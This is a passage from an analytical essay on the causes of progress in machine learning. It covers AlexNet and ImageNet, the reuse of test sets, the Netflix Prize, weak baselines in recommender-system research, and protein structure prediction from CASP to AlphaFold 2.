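Krizhevsky trained the network for about a week on two graphics processors (GPUs), chips made for video games that do many simple calculations at once. His rivals could have bought the same cards, and some already used them. A team from the University of Amsterdam trained a classifier on a GPU for the 2011 contest and came second in classification with an error of 31.0 per cent. GPUs gave a large advantage only to a method that could use the extra arithmetic well.

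The main ideas behind AlexNet were old. It is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image to detect the same pattern wherever it appears. Yann LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Labs had used such networks to read handwritten digits in the late 1980s, and had trained them in essentially the same way. Dropout, also from Toronto, was newer. It switches off random parts of the network during training so that the network can't depend too heavily on any one of them.

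Russakovsky and colleagues say that the amount of training data, an efficient program and GPUs together made it possible to learn directly from images. If this is right, the ten points can't be divided among the three, because the Toronto team probably wouldn't have won without all of them. Scale explains the timing better than openness does, since the ideas had been public for over twenty years. However, much of the scale was in the data, which the Toronto team had because others had collected it and given it away.

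The organisers separated the effects of data and methods in a later contest on object detection, in which a program must also draw a box around each object. The winning score nearly doubled between 2013 and 2014, from 22.6 to 43.9 out of 100, but the training set had also grown. The Amsterdam team's 2013 method gained 3.7 points when trained on the larger set, and its improved 2014 method gained almost six more on the same data. Other teams gained between one and four points from the extra data. Russakovsky and colleagues conclude that the rise came from better methods as well as more data. They did not hold compute constant, so some of the gain they attribute to methods may have come from bigger networks.

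### How the method spread

Krizhevsky published his GPU code as a library, cuda-convnet, so other researchers could train similar networks without writing the hardest part themselves. The original AlexNet source code became public only in 2025, through the Computer History Museum. Donoho's strict standard requires that a stranger be able to rerun the complete workflow, so by that standard AlexNet did not count as shared code for over twelve years.

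Deep convolutional networks spread very fast after 2012. The 2013 ImageNet contest attracted 24 teams, more than the previous three years combined, and the vast majority of entries used them. Nine teams beat AlexNet's score. One was Andrew Howard, a consultant who entered alone and got an error of 13.6 per cent, less than two points behind the winner. Teams from Oxford and Amsterdam had entered in 2012 with older methods. In 2013 Oxford cut its error from 27.0 to 15.2 per cent, and Amsterdam from 29.6 to 14.3 per cent. The images had not changed and one year of better hardware can't explain improvements that large, but the teams now knew of a method that worked.

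Convenient software came slightly later. Yangqing Jia, a student at Berkeley, released a library called Caffe in late 2013, too late for most of that year's entrants. At least four teams built on it in 2014, including Oxford's, which came second in classification to a Google team that by then included Jia. In object detection, the winner among teams that used only the official data built on a method that another Berkeley group had published in 2013. Almost all of the 36 teams in 2014 used convolutional networks, and the gap between first and second place in classification had shrunk to less than a percentage point.

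Donoho's account fits these two years very well. A laboratory that won by ten points lost its lead within a year, because everyone could learn how it had won and test their own version on the same images. The emergence explanation also allows for an abrupt lead, but it does not explain why a lone consultant could catch up so soon. The later gains did not come only from larger budgets. Google's 2014 network was much deeper and wider than its predecessors, but extra layers that compressed the data between steps kept the additional computation small.

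However, most entrants had already switched to neural networks before Caffe existed, using a paper, a GPU library and a public dataset. As with speech recognition in the 1990s, good shared code seems to have sped up a switch that had already started.

### Could another method have won?

Donoho claims in a footnote that a more explainable and much cheaper design could have matched AlexNet. He adds that if someone had entered such a design in 2012, it might have attracted the same wave of investment and led to its own series of improved designs. As evidence, he cites *Deep Network Classification by Scattering and Homotopy Dictionary Learning* by Zarka, Thiry and colleagues (2019).

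Their system begins with a scattering transform, a set of filters fixed in advance rather than learned from the data. The next stage represents each part of the image as a combination of a few patterns from a learned dictionary of 2,048. The result goes into a classifier copied from AlexNet's final layers. The table converts the accuracies they report into error rates.

| System | Top-5 error |
|---|---|
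| Fixed filters with AlexNet's final layers | 34.7% |
| Fixed filters, learned dictionary and a simple linear classifier | 26.3% |
| AlexNet, as a single network in a later software library | 20.9% |
| Fixed filters, learned dictionary and AlexNet's final layers | 19.0% |
| The same, with a second learned matrix | 16.3% |
| ResNet with 152 layers | 5.9% |

An entry with an error of 19.0 per cent would have beaten every team except Toronto's in 2012. (The winning entry's error was 16.4 per cent rather than 20.9 partly because it averaged the answers of several networks.) An earlier paper from the same line of research, *Scaling the Scattering Transform* (2017), had also matched AlexNet with fixed filters and fewer learned layers, with an error of 43.0 per cent against AlexNet's 43.1 when only the first guess counted. Donoho is therefore right that AlexNet's exact design was not the only one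 that could have won.

But the rival is much the same technology. Zarka and colleagues call it a deep convolutional network and train it in the same way as other neural networks. Without the learned dictionary, its error is 34.7 per cent, slightly worse than the weakest entry in 2012. If the dictionary stays but a simple linear classifier replaces AlexNet's layers, the error is 26.3 per cent, about the same as the runner-up's. The system needs both learned parts to achieve an improvement close to AlexNet's.

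The paper also gives little support to the rest of the footnote. It does not show a dramatic saving in computation. The system's learned representation has about 4 million parameters, compared with 2.5 million in the corresponding part of AlexNet. Zarka and colleagues say that reducing the number was not their aim, though they could remove most of the parameters with the error rising by less than two points. The claim that the system is easier to explain holds for the version with an error of 19.0 per cent. The version that reaches 16.3 per cent no longer computes what the theory describes, and they say that it is not mathematically understood. They also had seven more years of research and software to draw on than anyone who entered in 2012.

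Benjamin Recht puts the case for the contest more bluntly in *Benchmarking Culture* (2026), a summary of a talk. He jokes about getting "all monocausal" and then says that the ImageNet contest is why people use neural networks today instead of other methods. He and Donoho agree about how much power the contest had. If one public win could turn a field towards neural networks, a different winner might have turned it towards another method.

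People who credit scale have a good reply, which is that a method must keep improving after it wins. AlexNet's successors cut the error from 16.4 to 3.57 per cent in three years because deeper networks kept making good use of more computing. On this view, a rival that won in 2012 without that property would have stalled, and somebody would soon have tried a large neural network again. In speech recognition, a group at Microsoft had already reported a large drop in errors on Switchboard with a deep neural network in 2011, before AlexNet's win on ImageNet.

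The record after 2012 is not a fair test of this reply, though it seems to support it. The best system based on Fisher vectors, a leading older way of summarising an image, had an error of 25.7 per cent in 2011. By 2015 a hybrid of Fisher vectors and neural-network layers had reached 21.6 per cent, which was slow progress compared with that of neural networks. But hardly anyone was working on such methods by then. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues argue that when a single rule decides which ideas survive, ideas that don't fit it have no other way to gain acceptance. Their argument, which is close to Koch and Peterson's complaint about a single dominant approach, implies that a neglected method's poor record is weak evidence of what thousands of researchers might have achieved with it.

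A weaker version of Donoho's counterfactual is therefore plausible, in which a different neural network won in 2012 and started much the same history. His evidence does not show that another kind of method could have done so, let alone that it would have kept improving for a decade.

### Why thousands of uses did not ruin the test set

The argument so far relies on ImageNet scores, which are open to doubt because researchers used the same pictures for years. The contest's test labels stayed secret after 2010, but most papers report scores on the validation set, a separate set of 50,000 images whose labels anyone can download.

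Reusing a test set is less dangerous than it sounds, provided that the researchers choose all their methods before seeing any scores. A model's true error is its error on an endless supply of images from the same source. The measured error on n test images will differ from it by luck. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, says that the chance of a difference larger than ε is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). If researchers test k models, the chance that at least one score is off by more than ε is at most k times that. Setting this equal to d, the chance of failure one is willing to accept, and solving for ε gives:

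ε = √( ln(2k/d) / (2n) )

For 10,000 models (k), 50,000 images (n) and a 5 per cent chance of failure (d), 2k/d is 400,000, and its natural logarithm is about 12.9. Dividing by 2n, or 100,000, and taking the square root gives a margin of 0.0114. There is therefore at least a 95 per cent chance that all 10,000 scores are within about 1.1 percentage points of their true values. The margin is 0.6 points for a single model and 1.3 for a million. It grows slowly because the number of models appears only inside the logarithm.

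The guarantee disappears when people adapt their entries to earlier scores, because the factor k has to count every model that might have been tested. If each possible score leads to a different next model, the number of possible models multiplies with every round. The logarithm of k then grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so the margin can become very large.

Suppose someone wants to cheat on a test of 10,000 images, each showing either a cat or a dog. They submit 1,000 sets of answers chosen by coin flips. By luck, about half of these score slightly above 50 per cent. The cheat keeps those, reverses all the answers in the others, and submits the majority vote for each image. This final entry will score about 60 per cent on the test but would score 50 per cent on new pictures. For 1,000 methods fixed in advance, the formula would have given a margin of error of only 2.3 points.

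ImageNet researchers adapted their methods to earlier scores, as Donoho's account of tweaking and rescoring assumes, so the formula can't explain why the test set held up. Hardt says the field got away with it "mostly by sheer luck". Part of the reason may be that researchers, unlike the cheat, want methods that work. Many also tried new designs on CIFAR-10 before moving to ImageNet, so a design that merely suited one set of test images had a good chance of failing on the other. Experiments are needed to tell whether the damage was small.

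### New test sets

For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), researchers built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, following the original procedures as closely as they could, and ran existing models on them. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10.

The details of this result don't fit the failure that statisticians had predicted, despite the resemblance. If the models had been fitted to the old test images, their improvements on those images should have shrunk or vanished on new ones. The models stayed in almost the same order, and each point gained on the old test corresponded to more than a point on the new one. The researchers conclude that the new pictures were slightly harder and that the models performed badly under even this small change. Hoeffding's inequality does not cover this case, because it applies only to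 new images from exactly the same source.

In the ImageNot study, models ranked in the same order on noisy web pictures as they had on ImageNet. People had carefully checked ImageNet's pictures, while Hardt's group selected ImageNot's only by how well the surrounding text matched the class, as the group explains in *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, on the Max Planck Institute's website. Even so, each model's relative improvement over earlier models was the same on both datasets.

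Results like these are why Hardt trusts a benchmark's rankings but not its scores. His group has also proved that wrong labels do little harm to a ranking, and that with unreliable annotators it's best to collect just one label per image. In *Compass and certificate*, Sanmi Koyejo similarly says that a benchmark can guide progress without certifying that a system is ready for use. ImageNet's average score also hid large differences between classes. Even when Russakovsky and colleagues took the best result on each class from any 2012 to 2014 entry, accuracy differed by 41 points between the easiest class and the hardest.

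The open-research explanation depends on the leaderboard's rankings more than its exact scores. A researcher who copies the top entry needs to know that it is better than the others, but does not need to know its exact error on other people's photographs. The rebuilt test sets and ImageNot suggest that the ImageNet leaderboard ranked methods reliably, and so that the progress researchers built on was real. But the ImageNot comparison used networks from the ImageNet years, so it can't show whether a different dataset in 2012 would have favoured another kind of method.

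Rankings are also less stable when the task changes and not just the pictures. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Houlsby, Metzler and colleagues (2021) found, across several widely used sets of benchmarks, that a different choice of tasks could significantly change which algorithms looked best. This is compatible with Hardt's results, since ImageNet and ImageNot both involve sorting pictures into 1,000 classes, but it limits how far his conclusion extends to other tasks.

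ImageNet eventually became less useful as a benchmark, even for its own task. The organisers ended the classification contest after 2017, when the winning error was 2.25 per cent. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) compared the original labels with a new, more careful set. Scores on the two sets rose together among weaker models but were less closely correlated among the best ones. Several models already agreed with the new labels more often than the original labels did. Above that level, a higher score on the original labels may only mean that a model has learned to repeat the annotators' mistakes.

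## Recommender systems and prize contests, with and without shared code

ImageNet's entrants had public data, a contest and, soon after 2012, good shared code, so their success can't show which of these mattered most. Comparing prize contests is more useful because their rules on sharing differ. Donoho's best-known example of a contest without shared code is the Netflix Prize.

### The Netflix Prize

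In October 2006 Netflix, which then rented out DVDs by post, offered $1 million to anyone who could predict its customers' film ratings 10 per cent more accurately than its own program, Cinematch. According to Orr and Kang, the company's engineers were struggling to improve Cinematch. Netflix released about 100 million ratings, from one to five stars, that 480,189 customers had given to 17,770 films. It held back about three million more for scoring. A public leaderboard showed each entry's score on one part of these, and Netflix used secret scores on the other part to decide the winner.

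The measure was the root-mean-square error (RMSE):

RMSE = √( sum of squared errors / number of ratings )

An error is the difference, in stars, between the predicted rating and the real one. RMSE squares each error, so one error of two stars counts as much as four errors of one star. Cinematch had an RMSE of 0.9525 on the secret ratings, so the target was 0.8572.

| Date | Leading team | Improvement on Cinematch |
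|---|---|---|
| October 2007 | BellKor | 8.43% |
| October 2008 | BellKor in BigChaos | 9.44% |
| July 2009 | BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos | 10.06% |

More than four fifths of the improvement in the Netflix Prize came in the first year, and the rest took nearly two more. The winning team formed when BellKor, a group of AT&T researchers, merged with the Austrian team BigChaos and then with the Canadian team Pragmatic Theory. When the combined team passed the required 10 per cent improvement in June 2009, the rules gave everyone else 30 days to respond. Many of its rivals merged as The Ensemble and matched its score to four decimal places, but lost because they submitted their entry 20 minutes later.

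The teams merged because averaging the predictions of different programs reduces the error. Suppose two programs have the same RMSE, s, their errors average out to zero, and the correlation between their errors is r. The average of their predictions then has an RMSE of:

s × √( (1 + r) / 2 )

If two programs always make the same mistakes, the correlation between their errors is 1 and averaging their predictions does not reduce the error. If each has an RMSE of 0.90 and the correlation is 0.9, the average has an RMSE of about 0.877, which is 2.5 per cent lower even though the programs are very similar. A weaker program can therefore still improve the result if it makes mistakes on different films. The winning entry combined 104 algorithms.

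Netflix never used the winning entry. Orr and Kang quote two of its engineers, Xavier Amatriain and Justin Basilico, who said that the extra accuracy did not seem to justify the work of putting it into service. The business had also changed, since Netflix had started streaming in 2007 and could now see what people watched, paused and abandoned. But the same engineers said in a 2012 blog post that Netflix had adopted two of the methods behind BellKor's 2007 entry. One had an RMSE of 0.8914 and the other 0.8990, and together they reached 0.88. Netflix therefore got most of the improvement from two algorithms after one year, and did not use most of the other hundred or so.

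### What rivals could learn from one another

Donoho describes the Netflix Prize as a contest in which teams did not widely share code, "even after the fact". He is right about the code, but his complaint that rivals never learn how the winner won does not apply to the Netflix Prize. To collect any prize, a team had to license its method to Netflix and publicly describe how it worked. Because this rule covered the $50,000 progress prizes in 2007 and 2008, the leaders had to describe their methods twice while the contest was still running.

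Some entrants shared more than they had to. In December 2006 a programmer who called himself Simon Funk, then near the top of the leaderboard, explained his method on his blog with enough code for others to copy it. The method, matrix factorisation, gives every film and every customer a short list of numbers. To predict a rating, the program multiplies each number in the customer's list by the matching number in the film's list and adds the results. It learns the numbers by adjusting them slightly after each wrong prediction. Matrix factorisation became a standard part of the leading entries and was one of the two methods that Netflix adopted.

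Rivals could rebuild a method from a description, as in speech recognition in the 1990s. Shared code would have helped more with the final blend, which nobody could have rebuilt quickly from a paper. Few people would probably have wanted to rebuild it, though, since Netflix had the right to use it and didn't.

The prize also shows that privacy problems can disrupt data sharing. Netflix had removed names from the ratings, but Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov identified some customers by matching the ratings with reviews those customers had posted elsewhere. Netflix cancelled a planned second contest in 2010 after a privacy lawsuit.

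### Experiments on leaderboards and disclosure

One contest can't show what would have happened under different rules. Kevin Boudreau and Karim Lakhani compared two sets of rules in an experiment, described in *Cumulative Innovation & Open Disclosure of Intermediate Results* (2013). They divided 733 people into matched groups and gave them all the same bioinformatics problem. Some groups could see and reuse one another's solutions during the contest, while others had to work in secret.

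Fewer people took part under open disclosure, and they put in less effort than people in the secret groups, but their solutions were better on average. They concentrated on the approaches that were already scoring well, while people in the secret groups tried a wider range and produced solutions that varied more in quality.

Reuse saves work, but it weakens the incentive to produce new ideas, because a competitor who publishes a good one helps others beat it. It also draws people towards the same few ideas. The higher average supports Donoho, who expects progress to come from people improving each other's code. But a research field usually needs one excellent solution more than many decent ones, and a wider spread of attempts can produce a better best result even when the average is lower. The experiment covered a single problem, so it doesn't show how these benefits and drawbacks would balance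 over ten years, when people exploring a narrow range of ideas have more time to exhaust them.

The Netflix teams may have benefited from writing their own programs. They knew the same general methods, but their programs made different enough errors that merging teams improved the predictions. If everyone had started from BellKor's code in 2007, the teams might have gained less by merging in 2009.

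Jorge Lemus and Guillermo Marshall studied the effect of leaderboards in *Dynamic Tournament Design* (2021). In theory, a public ranking could improve or worsen results, since it may encourage people close behind the leader but persuade those far behind to give up. Lemus and Marshall used records of Kaggle contests to fit a model of how entrants decide whether to continue, then simulated the same contests without a leaderboard. They also ran student competitions with and without one. Both approaches suggested that a leaderboard improves results on average. Unlike the simulation, the student competitions do not depend on the model being right, so the agreement between them makes this some of the better evidence that a public score contributes to progress as well as recording it.

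Kaggle lets entrants choose whether to share their code. They can publish a notebook containing a working entry at any point in a contest, and anyone can copy it and submit a modified version. Many entrants publish one, even though this reduces their lead. The contests are also large enough for small changes to add up. Orr and Kang describe one from late 2023, on detecting essays written by a language model, in which 2,516 teams had made more than 38,900 entries, or about 15 each.

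### Neural recommenders that lost to older methods

After the Netflix Prize, most research on recommender systems went back to individual papers, in which researchers chose both the data and the methods they compared their own against. Neural networks came to dominate the field within a few years. In a typical paper, a new network beat every method it was compared with.

Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, checked whether these gains were real. They collected 18 papers from four leading conferences between 2015 and 2018 that proposed neural networks for recommending a short list of items to each user. Where the code or data was missing, they wrote to the researchers and waited 30 days. They could rerun only seven of the 18.

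They then compared those seven networks with much simpler methods. One recommends the most popular items to everybody. Another, nearest neighbours, recommends items that were liked by the same people as the items a user already likes. A third takes a short random walk from the user to an item, to another user who chose it, and on to another item. They tried about 35 settings for each simple method and kept the best. Six of the seven networks often lost to at least one simple method. On one dataset of product reviews, recommending the most popular items beat everything else by a large margin.

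The seventh network, Mult-VAE, beat the simple methods by 10 to 20 per cent. But on the Netflix ratings it was only slightly better than SLIM, a linear method from 2011, and slightly worse on some measures. A longer follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (2019), covered 26 papers, of which 12 could be rerun.

### How weak baselines create apparent progress

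Researchers call the older methods in such a comparison baselines. Most methods have settings that researchers must choose, such as how many neighbours to consult, and a poor choice can make a good method perform badly. A researcher who spends weeks tuning a new network and an afternoon tuning the baselines may, without cheating, find a difference that comes only from the tuning.

Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt complained in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) that papers often credit a new design with gains that came from better settings. In one of their examples, other researchers properly tuned an older type of language model, and it beat several designs that were supposed to have replaced it. Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by “Reproducible”?*, mention a similar case in metric learning, where programs learn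 to judge how alike two things are. Researchers there had changed the training procedure and other parts along with the feature they were promoting, which made the feature's effect look much larger than it was.

A weak baseline can also spread from one paper to the next. Neural collaborative filtering, a network published in 2017, became a standard baseline for newer networks. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues found that two simple methods beat it on data from the image-sharing site Pinterest, and that SLIM, a method from 2011, beat it on a collection of film ratings. A later network could therefore improve on neural collaborative filtering and still be worse than SLIM. A 2009 study of search engines had already found the same problem, concluding that years of published improvements "don't add up".

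Researchers can also mislead themselves through their choice of data. The 18 papers used more than 20 public datasets between them, most of which appeared in only one or two papers. Suppose a new method is exactly as good as an old one, so each has an even chance of winning on any dataset. A researcher who has to name three datasets in advance has a one in eight chance of winning on all three, while one who can try 20 and report any three has a chance above 99.9 per cent of finding three wins.

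This is an extreme case of what Houlsby, Metzler and colleagues call the benchmark lottery, in which a method looks superior for reasons other than being a better algorithm. Recommender systems are one of their examples. The researchers may not be aware of the selection. If 20 teams each try a method on a different dataset and only the successful teams publish, readers see the same misleading pattern.

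Ordinary mistakes add to the problem. The paper on a network called SpectralCF came with film ratings already divided into training and test data. On that division, the network found 50 per cent more of the right films than the best simple method did. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues noticed that the test data did not look like a random sample. When they divided the same ratings at random, as described in the paper, SpectralCF was about as good as recommending the most popular films. For two other networks, researchers had used the test data to decide when to stop training or which results to report, a more direct abuse than the gradual reuse of ImageNet's test set.

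### The same problems in 2025 and 2026

These findings were widely known by 2020, when the main conference on recommender systems created a track for papers that check or support earlier results. *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems* (Said and Bellogín, 2026) reviews the 51 papers the track accepted up to 2025. It reports better documentation and more sharing of code and data, but finds that the papers still relied on the same few datasets and measures as the rest of the field.

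Shehzad, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach (2025), in *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models*, repeated the 2019 exercise on networks designed to infer what a user is looking for. They found 13 suitable papers from leading journals and conferences and could run the code for five (38 per cent), almost the same proportion as in 2019. Each of the five networks performed worse than at least one traditional method.

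One of the networks, KGIN, took about 33 hours to train on the largest dataset in its paper, while a nearest-neighbours method took less than three minutes and gave better recommendations. KGIN scored surprisingly well on a music dataset, but 17,290 of the 23,566 users had some of their test data in the training data too.

The two newest networks in the study, DCCF (2023) and BIGCF (2024), are the most informative. Both came with working code and the exact data split, and both used the same three datasets. Shehzad and colleagues got almost the same scores as the original papers. The table shows, for each method, what share of the items users chose appeared in its top 20 recommendations.

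| Method | Gowalla (places visited) | Amazon Book | Tmall (online shopping) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCCF | 18.9% | 9.2% | 6.4% |
| BIGCF | 20.6% | 9.9% | 7.5% |
| Nearest neighbours (items) | 23.5% | 15.2% | 11.0% |
| Random walk, adjusted for popularity | 24.5% | 14.1% | 11.6% |

BIGCF and DCCF are both well behind much older methods. BIGCF is better than DCCF, so the first two rows on their own look like steady progress. The BIGCF paper compared its network with 15 others, but none was a well-tuned version of either traditional method. The methods compared with DCCF had to represent each user and item with only 32 numbers, a setting that can make a large difference and that a fair test would have tuned.

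Recommenders built on diffusion models, which learn to remove random noise and are best known for generating pictures, have followed the same pattern. Benigni and Ferrari Dacrema (2026), in *Diffusion Recommender Models and the Illusion of Progress*, found that well-tuned simpler methods consistently beat the scores reported in the original papers. In September 2026, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) still complained in *Eval4DiRec* that these recommenders had no common benchmark, and they published a framework that runs 14 of them with the same data handling and scoring.

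These results don't show that neural recommenders are useless. Shehzad and colleagues examined only five papers in one small area, and they mention another study in which networks beat carefully tuned traditional methods. Companies have also reported using complex models successfully, and their data may be part of the reason. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues point out that researchers in 2019 often used a few hundred thousand ratings, whereas Netflix had released 100 million. Someone who attributes progress to scale would expect large networks to do badly on so little data, whatever the researchers shared.

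### Whether missing practices explain the failures

A defender of the open-research explanation can reply that these researchers never followed the three practices. Most did not share code that others could run, they tested on different data, and there was no contest. On this view, Donoho's table of missing practices predicts the failures.

This is a fair reply for most of the papers. Even the five whose code ran in 2025 did not include the code for tuning or for the rival methods, so none met Donoho's standard of sharing the complete workflow. Openness also made the criticism possible. Shared code let Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues test seven networks, though nobody knows how the other 11 would have done. Shared data let them explain SpectralCF's score.

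The reply is weaker for DCCF and BIGCF. Their data, main code and measures were public, and BIGCF built directly on DCCF's evaluation, much as Donoho describes. BIGCF was a real improvement on DCCF, but DCCF was the wrong baseline. Neither network was tested in a contest with outside competitors, which seems to have mattered more than the missing scripts. In the Netflix Prize, people who believed in nearest neighbours entered their own programs and tuned them as hard as they could to win the money, whereas the researchers who tune the old method for an ordinary paper hope it will lose.

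This is a good argument for contests, and stronger than Donoho's, which is mostly about attention and a common goal. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, a 2025 position paper written largely by Kaggle staff, instead argues that contest organisers have long experience of stopping cheats from seeing the test data, and that researchers who evaluate language models now need the same protection. A contest that tests everyone on new data at the same time deals with both problems. It also leaves much less room for the benchmark lottery, because the organiser chooses the data before anyone knows who will do well on it.

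But the argument supports some of the three practices more than others. The Netflix contest had public data and written descriptions of the methods but little shared code, and its entrants made progress that held up on secret ratings. The recommender papers of 2023 and 2024 had public data and some good code, but hardly improved on older methods. The cases suggest that an independent contest matters most for knowing whether a method is better, while shared code mainly makes the method easier to build on.

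A fair test of the open-research explanation would be a recommendation task with a hidden test set, a public leaderboard and working code for every entry, including the old methods. If many capable teams worked on it for several years and none clearly beat well-tuned nearest neighbours, that would count against the explanation, because the practices would have failed to produce progress. A defender could still argue that there was nothing left to gain because people's tastes are partly unpredictable, but not if a company then achieved a large improvement on the same test using much more data and computing.

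## Protein structure prediction from CASP to AlphaFold 3

Since 1994, biologists have run CASP, a contest in which entrants use public data to predict the shapes of proteins, and independent judges score the predictions against structures withheld from the entrants. The largest gain came in 2020, 26 years after the contest began, from AlphaFold 2, a system built by the company DeepMind. If open research is the main cause of rapid progress, there must be some other reason that this gain took so long.

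### The task and the Protein Data Bank

A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues once they are in the chain, that folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the sequence of residues cheaply from DNA, but finding the shape by experiment can take months or years. By 2021 they had determined the shapes of about 100,000 different proteins and knew the sequences of billions, according to Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*. A program that could predict the shape from the sequence would close much of this gap.

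Experimenters deposit protein structures in the Protein Data Bank, a free public archive that opened in 1971 with seven entries. Most journals won't publish a new structure until it has been deposited. Anyone who wanted to predict structures therefore had a large shared dataset long before researchers in most other fields did.

### How a round of CASP works

In the early 1990s, several groups reported rapid progress in protein structure prediction. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021) say in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* that some of these successes may have been "postdiction", because the predictors already knew the answer. John Moult of the University of Maryland and his colleagues set up CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, to find out what the methods could do.

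CASP takes place every two years. The organisers ask laboratories for proteins whose structures they have solved, or are about to solve, but have not published. Entrants receive only the sequences and usually have three weeks to return their predictions, while automatic servers have 72 hours. Assessors who don't know the entrants' names then compare the predictions with the experimental structures. Afterwards the entrants meet at a conference, and the organisers publish every prediction and analysis. Entrants can't tune their programs to the test answers, as researchers could with ImageNet's public validation set, because the answers are still unpublished when they submit their predictions.

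The main score is the global distance test, or GDT. A program lays the predicted structure over the real one and measures how far each residue is from its true position, in ångströms (Å). An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, a little less than the width of a carbon atom. The score averages the percentages of residues that are within four distances:

GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

GDT is the average of the percentages of residues predicted within 1, 2, 4 and 8 Å of their experimental positions. If 40 per cent of the residues are within 1 Å, 60 per cent within 2 Å, 80 per cent within 4 Å and all of them within 8 Å, the GDT is 70. A random prediction scores 20 to 30. At about 50 the overall fold is usually right, and above 80 most details are usually right too. CASP's organisers treat a score above 90 as competitive with experiment, since experimental structures also contain errors.

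### Thirty years of scores

Predictors have always done best on proteins with a relative in the Protein Data Bank, whose structure they can use as a template. In 1994 their predictions for proteins without one were essentially random. Results improved quickly over the next few rounds of CASP, but Lupas and colleagues say that overall progress largely stopped after 2002 and did not resume until 2016. The contest stayed busy during this period, and in 2006 entrants submitted 48,339 three-dimensional models for about 100 proteins, according to the CASP website.

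Even during the standstill, predictions for small proteins without templates kept improving, and there was some progress on proteins with templates, which are easier to predict. Accuracy on these easier proteins rose more between 2014 and 2016 than in the previous ten years.

The table shows the best results on proteins without a usable template. It also gives the precision of contact prediction, which is the share of residue pairs predicted to touch that actually touch.

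| Year | Best models of the hardest proteins (GDT) | Best contact precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | Essentially random | Little better than 20% for many years |
| 2014 | Little overall gain since 2002 | 27% |
| 2016 | 52.9 on average | 47% |
| 2018 | 65.7 on average | 70% |
| 2020 | About 85 | No noticeable change |

The 2020 score is the value for the most difficult targets on a line fitted to all the results. It isn't strictly comparable with the two averages above it, but the rise is far too large for this difference in method to matter.

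The contact figures explain much of the recovery. If two residues touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often has to be matched by a mutation in the other, or the protein stops working. Researchers can look for such pairs by lining up the sequences of hundreds of related proteins. For years the method worked badly, because two residues that don't touch each other also tend to change together if they both touch a third. From about 2010, researchers used statistical methods that considered all pairs at once and could separate direct from indirect links. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2019), in *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction (CASP)*, credit these methods with most of the gain in 2016, and deep neural networks with the gain in 2018.

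The idea also spread quickly. According to CASP's website, 26 methods in 2016 predicted contacts better than the best method of 2014. Donoho's account predicts this rapid spread, which happened before DeepMind, the London AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, entered the contest.

### How much code the entrants shared

Donoho says that CASP has "rigorously" followed all three practices he describes for three decades. This is true of the shared data and the contest but only partly true of shared code, because CASP collects predictions rather than programs, and entrants explain their methods in abstracts and papers.

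Many groups ran public servers, where anyone could paste in a sequence and get back a predicted structure. *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction* (Moult, Fidelis and colleagues, 2007) reports that by 2006 the servers' accuracy was approaching that of human teams. But a server lets people use a program without letting them read or change it. *Improving fragment-based ab initio protein structure assembly using low-accuracy contact-map predictions*, which describes a program called C-QUARK, reports that some rival methods had no package that C-QUARK's developers could run themselves. They entered the 2018 round of CASP partly to get the direct comparison that shared code would otherwise have allowed.

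Servers also made it easy to copy an answer without improving it. For one protein in 2020, 11 of the 20 highest-ranked groups submitted the output of another group's server, run by the Chinese company Tencent, sometimes with small changes.

Incomplete code sharing, which someone who agrees with Donoho could blame for the slow years, may have contributed to them, but it can't explain why they ended as they did. The statistical advance of 2016 spread widely while code sharing was still incomplete, and the large improvement in 2020 came from a laboratory that had not yet released its program.

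### What DeepMind took and what it added

DeepMind entered CASP for the first time in 2018 with AlphaFold. AlphaFold came first by a larger margin than usual, but its model was the best for only about a third of the proteins. Several other groups had also turned to deep learning, and one from the University of Missouri came third of 98, as Hou, Wu and colleagues (2019) report in *Protein tertiary structure modeling driven by deep learning and contact distance prediction*.

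In 2020 DeepMind returned with AlphaFold 2, a completely new design, which had a median GDT of 92.4. Half of its structures had a backbone error below 0.96 Å, compared with 2.8 Å for the next best method, and other groups did better on only four proteins. One assessor said that the group was either close to solving the problem or had cheated somehow. Lupas and colleagues, who were also assessors, checked using a protein whose structure they had spent almost ten years failing to work out from their X-ray measurements. With AlphaFold 2's prediction as a starting point, they solved it easily.

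Very little of this would have been possible without public work. DeepMind trained the network on structures from the Protein Data Bank and used standard public tools to search public databases for related sequences. It also used a collection of more than two billion sequences that it had helped to build and then released, and several rival teams used this collection too. When Jumper and colleagues removed it, the average GDT fell by only 0.4 points. Removing another large public database instead lowered the average by 0.7 points, because each could largely make up for the loss of the other. Removing both lowered it by 6.1 points.

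Many of the ideas were public too. Biologists had introduced the use of residues that change together. Attention, which determines the parts of its input a network combines, came from language processing, where Google researchers had built the transformer around it in 2017. After the 2018 round, the biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi had proposed training a single network to predict structure directly from sequence, instead of predicting distances and then fitting a shape to them.

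DeepMind turned these ideas into a working design, AlphaFold 2, which maintains one table for the related sequences and another for pairs of residues. Each table repeatedly updates the other. Two residues that are both near a third can't be far from each other, so the network adjusts the pairs in groups of three. A further stage treats each residue as a rigid body that can move and turn freely, and places all of them in space. The whole network then runs again on its own output. DeepMind also used a trained network to predict about 350,000 unknown structures, kept the high-confidence predictions, and trained a new network on those together with the known structures.

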